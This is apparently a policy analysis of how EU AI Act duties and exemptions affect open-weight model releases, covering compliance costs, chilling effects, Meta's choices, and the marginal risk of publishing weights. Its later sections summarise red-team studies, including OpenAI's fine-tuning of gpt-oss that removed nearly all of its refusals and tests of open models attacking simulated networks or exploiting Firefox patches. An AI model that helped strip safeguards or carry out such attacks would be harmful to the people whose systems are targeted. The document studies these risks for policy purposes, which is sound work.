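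The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed rules would cover developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants these figures reviewed annually and the compute threshold eventually replaced with measures of capability. The financial test spares universities, but it would also spare a small company that published a very dangerous model, even though the harm wouldn't depend on the company's revenue. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to compute limits for pacing the whole industry.

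### A burden on the best open models

Duties based on capability would fall on the open models that people find most useful. Use of open-weight models on OpenRouter surged partly because they became good enough to run agents, and a model that can manage a long software project can probably carry out more of a cyberattack too. In the earlier formula, *s* (what other people gain from a release) and *h* (the harm they suffer) tend to rise together. A high capability score therefore can't show lawmakers which is larger, but it does show that the question is important enough to justify paying for a careful test.

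The tests themselves needn't put open developers at a disadvantage. If testing delays the release of every frontier model by two months, open models stay as far behind closed ones as before. Testing also costs little compared with training a frontier model, which a volunteer group is unlikely to do at all.

The larger loss comes when a model does badly in the tests and its developer can't publish it. Verified researchers may still get access, but a small company that wants to adapt the model or a group working on a neglected language may not, even though neither poses any danger. Tiered release doesn't remove this serious loss, which is easier to justify when the tests have found a specific danger than when a model has merely crossed a compute threshold.

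### Lighter duties for full openness

Others think an exemption should depend on how much the developer shares. The Open Source Initiative argued in September 2026 that weights alone let people run and adapt a model but not fully study or modify it. The weights offer some insight into why a model gave a particular answer, but a full inspection also requires the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it. On this view, publishing only the weights is useful but doesn't earn a developer the same legal treatment as Ai2, which publishes nearly everything.

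Critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a model as open to gain goodwill or legal advantages but withholds much of what others need to study it. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, looked for open-washing by assessing more than 45 text and image generators on 14 aspects of openness, including training data, code, documentation, licence and means of access. Many models that their makers called open source were open-weight at best, and companies were especially reluctant to disclose their training and fine-tuning data. The paper concluded that openness is a matter of degree, so lawmakers shouldn't judge it by a single feature such as the licence.

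Their survey shows that companies withheld information, but it doesn't show that the AI Act caused this, because the Act's duties on these models didn't yet apply. Mozilla's 2026 survey of open releases suggests that the practice has continued.

Open Future criticised the exemption within days of the political deal on the AI Act. Its *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) argues that well-run open projects already produce most of the documentation the Act requires, so they hardly need an exemption. Open Future says the exemption instead lets open models be less transparent and less well documented than closed ones, and encourages companies to use open licences "while violating their spirit". It wanted to drop the exemption for general-purpose models and rely on the Act's two tiers of duties.

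Open Future was right about what regulators see, but less right about what the public sees. The documentation for a closed model goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, while anyone can examine an open model's weights. The exemption is also a weaker incentive to publish weights than it sounds, because publishing them lets competitors host the model, which is a large sacrifice to avoid some paperwork. It is more likely to affect companies that were going to publish their weights anyway. They get the full benefit without releasing their training data or code, so the law gives them no reason to release those too.

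### What openness can replace

Even complete transparency does little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model to write malware doesn't need the original training data. *Beyond the Binary* warns that publishing data and code along with the weights gives attackers more to work with. But published data also lets outsiders check whether a developer removed dangerous material before training. That only helps if someone does the checking, and Tse and colleagues caution that outsiders need skills and coordination to act on what they find.

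Deciding how much openness to require is also hard. If lawmakers adopted the Open Source Initiative's definition, the exemption would protect research groups, which often have the fewest staff for paperwork, but leave out the models that most people build on. A looser standard would cover those models but would mostly reward companies for what they already do.

Lawmakers could consider each duty separately, rather than set a single cut-off, and excuse a developer from a duty only when the developer's publications already serve the same purpose. If a developer publishes its training code, test results and a full account of its computing resources, regulators gain little from a private file that repeats them. If it publishes the whole dataset, a summary adds little. Neither kind of publication can replace a safety test. The AI Act applies this logic to systemic-risk models, but below that level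 it excuses open developers from documenting the training process even if they have published very little about it.

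## Do obligations change what developers release?

Legal duties could lead a developer to drop a planned release, but an exemption for open models could persuade a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. Economists can work out when each should happen if developers respond only to money. It is harder to find out whether either has happened, because the duties are recent and there is little evidence of models that were never published.

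### A game between two developers

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, treat the choice as a game. One company, the developer, has trained a general-purpose model. Another, the specialist, may fine-tune it for a particular market. They bargain over how to divide the revenue, but before they do, a regulator announces how open a model must be for its developer to avoid a regulatory cost. The game uses these quantities:

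- ω is the model's openness, from almost 0 (fully closed) to 1 (everything published, with no limits on use). At exactly 0 the developer releases nothing.
- θ is the openness the regulator requires.
- p is the regulatory cost of a model that is less open than θ.
- α0 is the model's performance before fine-tuning and α1 its performance afterwards. Revenue equals α1.
- δ is the share of revenue the developer gets from a closed model.
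- ε is the gain in reputation from an open model, per unit of performance.
- c is the cost of running the model, also per unit of performance.

The developer's payoff is

U = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α1 − α0ω − c(1 − ω)α1 − p

where the final p applies only if ω is below θ. As the developer opens the model, it swaps its share of the revenue for reputation and pays more to document and release the model (α0ω). It also saves on running costs, because users run the model themselves.

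A developer that wants to avoid p has no reason to stop just short of the threshold, so the comparison is between staying almost fully closed and opening exactly as far as θ. The two payoffs are

closed: (δ − c)α1 − p

open: (εθ + δ(1 − θ))α1 − α0θ − c(1 − θ)α1

Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives the paper's Proposition 3. The developer stays closed if

p < θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1

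The right-hand side is the developer's net loss from opening its model. This is the revenue it gives up plus the cost of the release, minus the value of some added reputation and some savings on running costs. A regulatory cost smaller than this net loss won't change the developer's decision.

For example, if performance is fixed at α0 = α1 = 1, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, c = 0.01 and θ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.01) = 0.695. This is the regulatory cost p at which the open and closed models lose the same amount. The closed model earns 0.49 before the regulatory cost, while opening the model loses 0.205. Once p passes 0.49, both choices lose money, so the developer does better by releasing nothing, even if p is above 0.695.

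Regulation can work in the full game because the developer and the specialist renegotiate how they split revenue. In one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, the model starts out weak (α0 = 0.1, with c = 0.05 and ε = 0.1). Without regulation, the developer keeps the model closed, the specialist barely improves it, and each company earns about 0.048. If the regulator sets θ = 0.6 and p = 0.05, the developer's share of revenue rises from 53 to 97 per cent. The developer opens the model to 0.6, and the specialist raises performance to about 0.27. The developer earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

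With that 97 per cent share, a closed model would have earned the developer 0.092 without the regulatory cost and 0.042 with it. Any p above about 0.035 therefore makes opening the better choice. The formula in Proposition 3 gives a much higher threshold, 0.195 if α1 is 0.27, because it assumes that the open and closed models reach the same final performance, but in the example nobody would have improved the closed one. The formula is a reasonable guide when fine-tuning adds little, but it overstates the cost needed when others can greatly improve an open model.

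### When open models also bear a cost

In this game an open model costs its developer nothing in regulation. European law isn't so generous, since even a developer who qualifies for the exemption needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Call the cost of these remaining duties k. The open payoff falls by k, so the developer now stays closed if

p < θ(δ + α0/α1 − ε − c)α1 + k

The regulatory cost of a closed model has to rise by k to have the same effect. In the example with the weak model, a k of 0.02 would move the turning point from about 0.035 to 0.055. If the revenue share stayed the same, the developer would no longer open the model at a p of 0.05.

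If k equals p, the rule makes every release less profitable by the same amount, so it gives developers no reason to prefer an open one. This is roughly the case for systemic-risk models under the AI Act, whose providers have the same duties whether or not the weights are public.

The extension also separates the cost of complying with duties on closed models, p, from the cost of complying with duties on open ones, k. A company that could sell access to its model considers p − k, the amount it saves by opening the model. A volunteer group with no closed product chooses between releasing an open model and doing nothing, so only k matters to it, and k is the cost at issue in warnings of a chilling effect on research collectives. Lawmakers could double the duties on closed models without affecting such a group, but a small rise in k might stop it from publishing.

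### Three outcomes, and what the game leaves out

Regulation can leave both companies better off when the model is weak, as in the example, but with a stronger model it can only move money between them. When α0 = 1 and c = 0.01, each company earns about 0.49 without regulation, and a higher openness threshold benefits the specialist at the developer's expense. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta's release of Llama's weights, which meant giving up licensing revenue while others used the weights to build models such as Vicuna and Alpaca.

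In the remaining outcome, regulation does not make the model more open. If the required openness is too high relative to the regulatory cost, the developer pays that cost, keeps the model closed and has less money. The specialist also earns less because its share of the revenue shrinks. If the required openness and the regulatory cost are both very high, the developer withdraws the model and nobody earns anything.

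The game has only one developer and one specialist, so no rival can publish a similar model or undercut the price. It puts openness on a single scale, although a company might publish its weights and hide its data. It also omits the harm an open model might do to other people. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator has to consider safety, but they count more openness and better performance as good in their calculations. A release that counts as a success in the game could therefore be one a regulator should have prevented. Since the payoffs aren't in euros, the game can't show whether the AI Act's costs are large enough to matter.

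### Compliance costs and training budgets

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the think tank The Future Society, estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's version of the duties, which was stricter than the final law for most models. It assumed a company would need five extra full-time staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and longer for larger ones. It added two rounds of outside evaluation, in case the model failed the first, and a flat €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system.

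| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost less than twice as much for the largest model as for the smallest, although the investment is 33 times as large. It called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules than negotiators were then considering. The estimates are rough, based on interviews, job advertisements and costs in other regulated industries, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion for large companies. Even if compliance at 10^25 FLOP cost ten times as much as estimated, it would be about 4 per cent of the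 investment.

The investment figures are on the high side because they include buying the chips outright and a year of salaries. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions. A compliance cost of €0.98 million would be about 3 per cent of a €30 million training cost. But training budgets are growing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that individual training programmes for this year's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports projections of one to three billion dollars per model for late 2027.

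None of this applies to a small team, because every row in the table includes €41 million for staff, which The Future Society got by halving OpenAI's wage bill for 2022. For a research group that spends €1 million on a model, the flat €360,000 alone would be 36 per cent of the budget, so the coalition of open developers had good reason to object to Article 28b.

Most of the €360,000 was for a quality management system, which the final AI Act doesn't require for general-purpose models. The Future Society cites a European Commission estimate of €20,000 to €30,000 for the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system. That would be 2 or 3 per cent of the research group's budget, but the group doesn't have to write this documentation if its model qualifies for the open-source exemption. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. Those could take a good deal of work if the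 group kept poor records of its data, and none of these estimates includes a separate cost for them.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites much higher estimates, in which the AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000. The 17 per cent figure comes from a paper published in 2021, when the draft Act hardly addressed general-purpose models, and both figures are upper limits for AI systems. They are therefore weak evidence of what it costs to publish a model's weights.

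Yew and colleagues use the same figures to explain why companies might get around the rules instead of withdrawing their products. That would weaken the law without reducing the number of open models.

### The cost of not knowing

Working out whether the law applies may burden researchers more than complying with it. *Position* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) examines the AI Act's two exemptions for science, one for models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and the other for research and testing before a model is placed on the market. A group could therefore be exempt throughout its research but lose the exemption by publishing the finished model.

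Wernick and Meding's reading of the unclear text is plausible, but they overstate the consequences for many groups. They write that researchers would face the same requirements as Meta, Google or Anthropic. But a university that publishes a small general-purpose model under an open licence would normally have only the two remaining duties, while Google has the full set for its most advanced models. Wernick and Meding interpret the law and have no data on whether anyone has stopped publishing.

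Some evidence on behaviour comes from Hugging Face. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched for the AI Act in the public description pages, discussions and change records of the site's models, datasets and applications up to September 2026. Two people classified every match. Only 1,394 (0.033 per cent) of more than 4.2 million description pages mentioned the Act. Most of those mentions were a sentence or two claiming compliance or telling users that compliance was their responsibility.

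Nine pages claimed that the Act, or part of it, didn't apply. One developer attributed the 10^23 FLOP threshold to the Act, but it comes from the Commission's guidelines. Mistakes like this support the complaint that the rules are hard to follow, but this developer still published the model.

The study also found one case that looks like a chilling effect. Stability AI announced that it had withdrawn Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly to tidy up its range of models and partly to "get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act in 2026". It had released both models in 2022, so it had until August 2027 to make them comply, well after it withdrew them. The loss to users was probably small because the company had published newer image generators, but anyone partway through a project with the old ones had to find a copy elsewhere. Because Stability AI gave two reasons, nobody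 outside the company can tell whether the Act alone would have led it to withdraw the models.

The rarity of such notices is only weak evidence that the law has little effect. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues could find models that developers had published and later removed, but not models that developers decided against publishing, since those have no Hugging Face page where a notice could appear.

Their study suggests that many people publish models without thinking about the law. It cites earlier research that found only 37.8 per cent of models on the site declared a licence in machine-readable form. Some developers may therefore wrongly assume that they qualify for the open-source exemption. Many of these models are minor adaptations whose makers have no duties under the Act, so the number at risk is hard to estimate.

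### Meta withholds a model from Europe

The clearest case of a company keeping an open model out of the EU is Meta's multimodal version of Llama, which could handle images, audio and video as well as text. In July 2024 Meta said it would release the model, but not in the EU, and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the problem was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act, which was about to enter into force.

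Meta had announced in May that it would train future models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and had sent users in the EU more than two billion notifications about how to opt out. In June regulators ordered it to pause the plan, and privacy authorities across the region then sent it dozens of questions. Meta still planned to offer the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law, because it found the British regulators more predictable. It also went ahead with releasing a larger, text-only Llama model in the EU.

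The company, the model and the wording of the law were almost the same in the EU and the UK, but only the EU lost the model. This suggests that the cause was how regulators applied the law, or at least how Meta viewed their approach. But Meta was in a dispute with those regulators and wanted them to give way, so it had a reason to make the consequences look severe. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes a later open letter in which Meta, Ericsson and Spotify criticised the EU's "inconsistent regulatory decision making" and drew attention to open and multimodal models.

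Meta said its decision meant that European businesses wouldn't be able to use the multimodal models, even though it was publishing them under an open licence. Axios notes that companies elsewhere might also be unable to offer products in Europe that contained them. So a legal obligation, or uncertainty about one, can keep an open model from people who would have used it. The case doesn't show that the AI Act's duties have this effect, because the Act's requirement to summarise training data is much less demanding than an order to stop training on it.

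### Who signed the Code of Practice

Meta objected to the AI Act more directly a year later, when it refused to sign the Code of Practice. PPC Land quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

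Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. The list did not include Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which publish some of the most widely used open-weight models.

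Mistral AI, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which have all published weights, signed the Code, so the list of signatories doesn't suggest that open developers find it unacceptable. The companies that sell access to closed models also signed. The Code is voluntary, so refusing to sign it doesn't remove a model from Europe. Chinese companies have continued to publish their weights without signing.

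Mistral is the most useful comparison with Meta, because it is based in France and can't easily leave the European market. In July 2024, more than a year before the AI Act's duties applied, it published the weights of Mistral Large 2 under a licence that restricted commercial use. In December 2025, four months after they applied, it published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use. The Act may have slightly encouraged this move towards openness, since models with restrictions on commercial use don't qualify for the exemption. Competition from Chinese models with permissive licences is at least as good an explanation, and one company's choice isn't enough to tell which is right.

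### Open releases since August 2025

Open releases did not slow after 2 August 2025, which suggests the duties had no large chilling effect. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b that month, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, new models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and many smaller ones followed over the next year. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted just over three million models on Hugging Face by September 2026, up from about 250,000 in mid-2023.

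This is good evidence against a collapse, but poor evidence about smaller effects. Most of those three million models are probably adaptations or copies, so losing a few originals would barely change the total. Open development was also growing quickly for other reasons. If the law had prevented 10 of 100 important releases, the remaining 90 could still be double the previous year's count. Many of the leading developers are in China and earn most of their money outside Europe, so they may respond less to European law than a small European laboratory would.

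The duties have also had little time to influence developers. Mätzler described the Commission's approach before it could impose fines as "very cooperative". The first year therefore shows how developers behaved when they had duties but little reason to fear a penalty, and it may not be a good guide to later years.

### Why some companies keep their best models closed

Meta released the weights of every main generation of Llama. In April 2026 it launched a new family of models with *Introducing Muse Spark*, but didn't release the weights. In September, the company wouldn't say whether it would release those of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). These decisions might look like a retreat caused by regulation.

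On 15 October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, Constantin (2026) argues that the AI Act's exemption rewards developers for releasing a weaker model while keeping a stronger one closed.

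That is only partly right. The exemption could reward Meta for opening the weaker model, if its licence qualifies and its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. By the usual formula, a model with its 42 billion active parameters reaches that threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens, which is within the range of current training runs. Above the threshold, the exemption gives Meta no reason to choose between opening a model and keeping it closed. In the game, k equals p, and Meta would have much the same duties for Muse Wonder if it published the weights. Some of those duties might be harder to carry out once strangers had copies, which would be a reason to stay closed, but that reason doesn't come from the exemption.

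Where Meta has withheld models also suggests that European law was not its reason for keeping Muse Wonder closed. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU and released it elsewhere, but in 2026 it kept Muse Wonder closed everywhere, including in the United States, which has no comparable duties. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, referred to security and performance when discussing the two models, though he may have had other reasons that he didn't mention.

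Commercial motives explain the pattern well. In Qiu and colleagues' game-theoretic analysis, developers tend to close their models as performance rises, even without regulation. A weak model attracts few paying customers, so its developer gains by letting others improve it. Once the model is strong, the developer can sell subscriptions immediately, and publishing it would let competitors sell the same thing. This fits Meta's choice to open one model and sell access to a better one.

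Qiu and colleagues use an earlier assessment of which parts of each model its developer had withheld, including data, code and weights. Meta withheld 43 per cent of the parts for the first Llama and 80 per cent for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. EleutherAI withheld nothing for Pythia, a much weaker model, while Google withheld 92 per cent for Gemini. The comparison covers only 15 models and counts each part equally, but Meta had clearly become more secretive by April 2024. That was more than a year before the AI Act's duties applied, so Llama's missing documentation can't be counted as a result of the Act.

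### What happened to apps after the GDPR

Since the record on AI models is so short, an older law, the GDPR, may help show what a chilling effect looks like. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model, they estimated that consumers lost about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run.

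The fall in new apps is more worrying than the removal of existing ones, which often had few users and whose loss may not matter much. Nobody knows in advance which new apps will succeed, so a law that halves their number is likely to prevent some very good ones. Similarly, a rule might not affect popular open models but still stop a small laboratory from publishing one that would have become important.

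There are good reasons not to apply the GDPR app figures to AI. Many apps earned money from the personal data that the GDPR regulates, so the law affected their income as well as their paperwork. The AI Act's basic duties don't stop a developer from selling a service. A company that has spent millions on training a model also has a stronger reason to pay for the remaining compliance work than a programmer who made an app in a few weeks and can abandon it without much regret. Finally, the GDPR covered every app that handled Europeans' personal data, but the AI Act exempts most open developers from most of its basic duties.

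The analogy with those app makers is fairly good for developers with small budgets and no legal staff, such as a university group or a volunteer who trains a model for a neglected language, but it is poor for Meta or Alibaba.

The app study also measured the law's costs but not its benefits. Some apps may have disappeared because they collected data their users would never have agreed to share, and that is a benefit of the law as well as a loss of choice. A fall in open releases would need to be interpreted with the same care, because the law would be working as intended if the missing models would have failed a reasonable safety test.

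### How to measure a chilling effect

A count of published models leaves out those that developers trained but did not release. Some of these could be found in conference papers, because researchers usually describe a model in a paper whether or not they publish its weights. The share of these papers that come with weights shows how often researchers choose to publish them.

That share could fall for reasons unrelated to the law, such as the rising value of a good model. A study therefore needs a comparison group that the duties don't cover. Narrow models are a possible choice, for instance those that only transcribe speech or predict the weather. The estimate is then

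effect = (G₂ − G₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

where G is the share of general-purpose models whose developers publish the weights, N is the same share for narrow models, and the numbers 1 and 2 mean before and after the duties apply. Suppose that G falls from 70 to 62 per cent while N falls from 80 to 77 per cent. General-purpose models fell by 8 points and narrow ones by 3, so the estimated effect of the law is a fall of 5 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two shares would have moved together without the law, and researchers can check whether they did so in earlier years.

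*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) used the same method to study how Meta's release of the first LLaMA model affected researchers' work on GitHub, comparing people who worked on language models with contributors to projects outside AI. Activity among the language-model researchers dropped in the week of the release, probably because they were trying out the new model, and then picked up. The paper warns that its data and method don't support strong causal claims. Language-model research was changing so quickly in 2023 that almost any other field would make a poor comparison.

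A study of the AI Act would have the same problem and some others. Stability AI withdrew its models in preparation for the law, so a study that measures changes from August 2026 would miss that withdrawal. Developers of narrow models, who form the comparison group, may also release fewer models because they aren't sure whether the Act covers them. The study would then underestimate the Act's effect.

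Researchers could check whether an unusual number of models have training compute just below 10^25 FLOP and few have just above it, as would be expected if developers were avoiding the systemic-risk duties. Outsiders often have to guess a model's compute, though, and an error of 30 per cent could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Researchers could also record which models developers offer in the United Kingdom but not in the EU, as Meta did in 2024. This would miss models that a developer withheld from everyone because of EU law.

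The Commission could run the most convincing test itself. If 200 research groups asked whether the AI Act applied to a model they planned to publish, and the AI Office could answer only half of them quickly, it could choose those groups by lottery and record how many in each half published within a year. The two halves would be similar on average apart from the quick answer, so a large difference would probably come from the advice. This would separate the effect of legal uncertainty from the burden of the duties, and the Commission could reduce that uncertainty without changing the law.

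## How much risk does releasing the weights add?

If legal duties stop some developers from publishing their weights, the public loses useful models but also avoids whatever harm those models would have caused. To compare the two, lawmakers need an estimate of marginal risk, the risk an open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. A list of the harms a model could enable isn't enough, because almost any capable model, like a search engine, can help someone do harm.

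In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to estimate how much risk releasing a model's weights adds, based on how computer security experts analyse threats. Some of the paper's authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

### Six steps, applied to software flaws

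The framework has six steps. One of the paper's own examples, the automated search for security flaws in software, shows what each step involves:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here someone uses a model to search software for flaws they can exploit. It could be a lone hacker, a small group or a government.
2. Describe the risk that would exist without open models. Hackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it crashes. They also need only one usable flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
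3. Describe the defences that would exist without open models. Companies protect their systems in layers, so that a single flaw doesn't give an attacker everything. They also search their own software for flaws, and some pay outsiders to report them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had used an open model this way. Closed models were easier to monitor, but honest security staff search for flaws too, so a closed developer would have had trouble telling them from attackers.
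5. Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk. Defenders can use language models as well, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumed that defenders would keep their access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

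Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also checked seven earlier studies of different threats against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. None of those six studies could therefore show on its own that open models had made society less safe, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits. It also can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. The first step is harder than it looks, too. Zhang found that developers' risk assessments often leave the attacker undefined, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test designed around an amateur attacker is weak evidence of what a government programme could do with the same model.

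The software example looks worse in 2026, mainly because of step 4. Firefox's developers publish a security fix in their public code before the finished update reaches users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether someone could use GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks in the meantime. It worked for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

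The research group Epoch AI ran this as a test, with no real victims. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit a malicious website. Still, nobody had evidence like this in 2024. The result also suggests a defence for step 5, since software makers could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it. The assumption in step 6 that better models wouldn't upset the balance now looks doubtful. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

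### The lag behind closed models

The evidence in step 4 depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. At first, a new capability exists only in closed models, whose developers can monitor its use. Defenders with access to those models can find and fix flaws before everyone else has the same capability.

Suppose that it takes F months to fix a set of flaws and get people to install the fixes, counting from the day a closed model first makes them easy to find. An open model with the same ability arrives after L months. Anyone can then use the open model to exploit the remaining flaws for

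F − L

months, or not at all if L is greater than F. If F is nine months and the lag is six, people are exposed for three months. If the lag is only three months, they are exposed for six. This assumes that defenders get early access to the closed model and that its safeguards keep attackers out. If attackers can already get around the safeguards, the open release gives them less that is new.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the overall lag between open-weight and closed models with an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight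 model, was 177 days behind.

These figures grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka compared only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

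Most other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI has its own general index, and Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis from before Kimi K3, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones. For cyberattacks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index of cyber tests. The UK's AI Security Institute uses its own hacking tasks and gives its latest estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

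| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall score, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Overall score, average for early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |
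| Barry | Cyber tests, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The difference between public and secret questions is a reason for caution about the shortest estimates. Developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on material that resembles a public benchmark, so the model may look closer to the best closed ones than it is. For lawmakers worried about cyberattacks, the cyber figures are more relevant than the overall ones, since a model can be good at most things and still be bad at hacking.

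Kimi K3 was one such model. British and American government testers examined it in July 2026, partly with a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

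Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is far better at hacking. In December the AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated company networks. On one of them, Kimi completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, that difference is not meaningful. Neither model got through the hardest network.

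The Institute thinks open models' lag behind closed ones has stayed roughly the same since July. But closed models improved enormously at long hacking tasks in the spring, and by autumn models anyone can download had made the same improvement. The risk can therefore grow while the lag, which is how much warning defenders have, stays the same.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but could not train such a model from scratch. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported only how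 often a model refused dangerous requests.

They compared the result with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

Retraining easily removed almost all of the model's refusals, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access.

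The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. No version of it did better than o3, and none of the models could complete an attack on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but wouldn't significantly advance it.

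OpenAI was judging its own product, but the tests were unusually demanding, since few attackers have training tools as good as OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way, so their comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Other limitations could have made them underestimate it. Their training dataset was fairly small, their other tools were simple, and a more skilled team might have got more out of the model. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

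The larger problem with using these results today is their age. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers could treat a model's failure on a simulated network as normal, but Kimi K3.1 Pro now sometimes succeeds on the AI Security Institute's networks, which have defences such as real-time antivirus software.

### Can small additions become a large risk?

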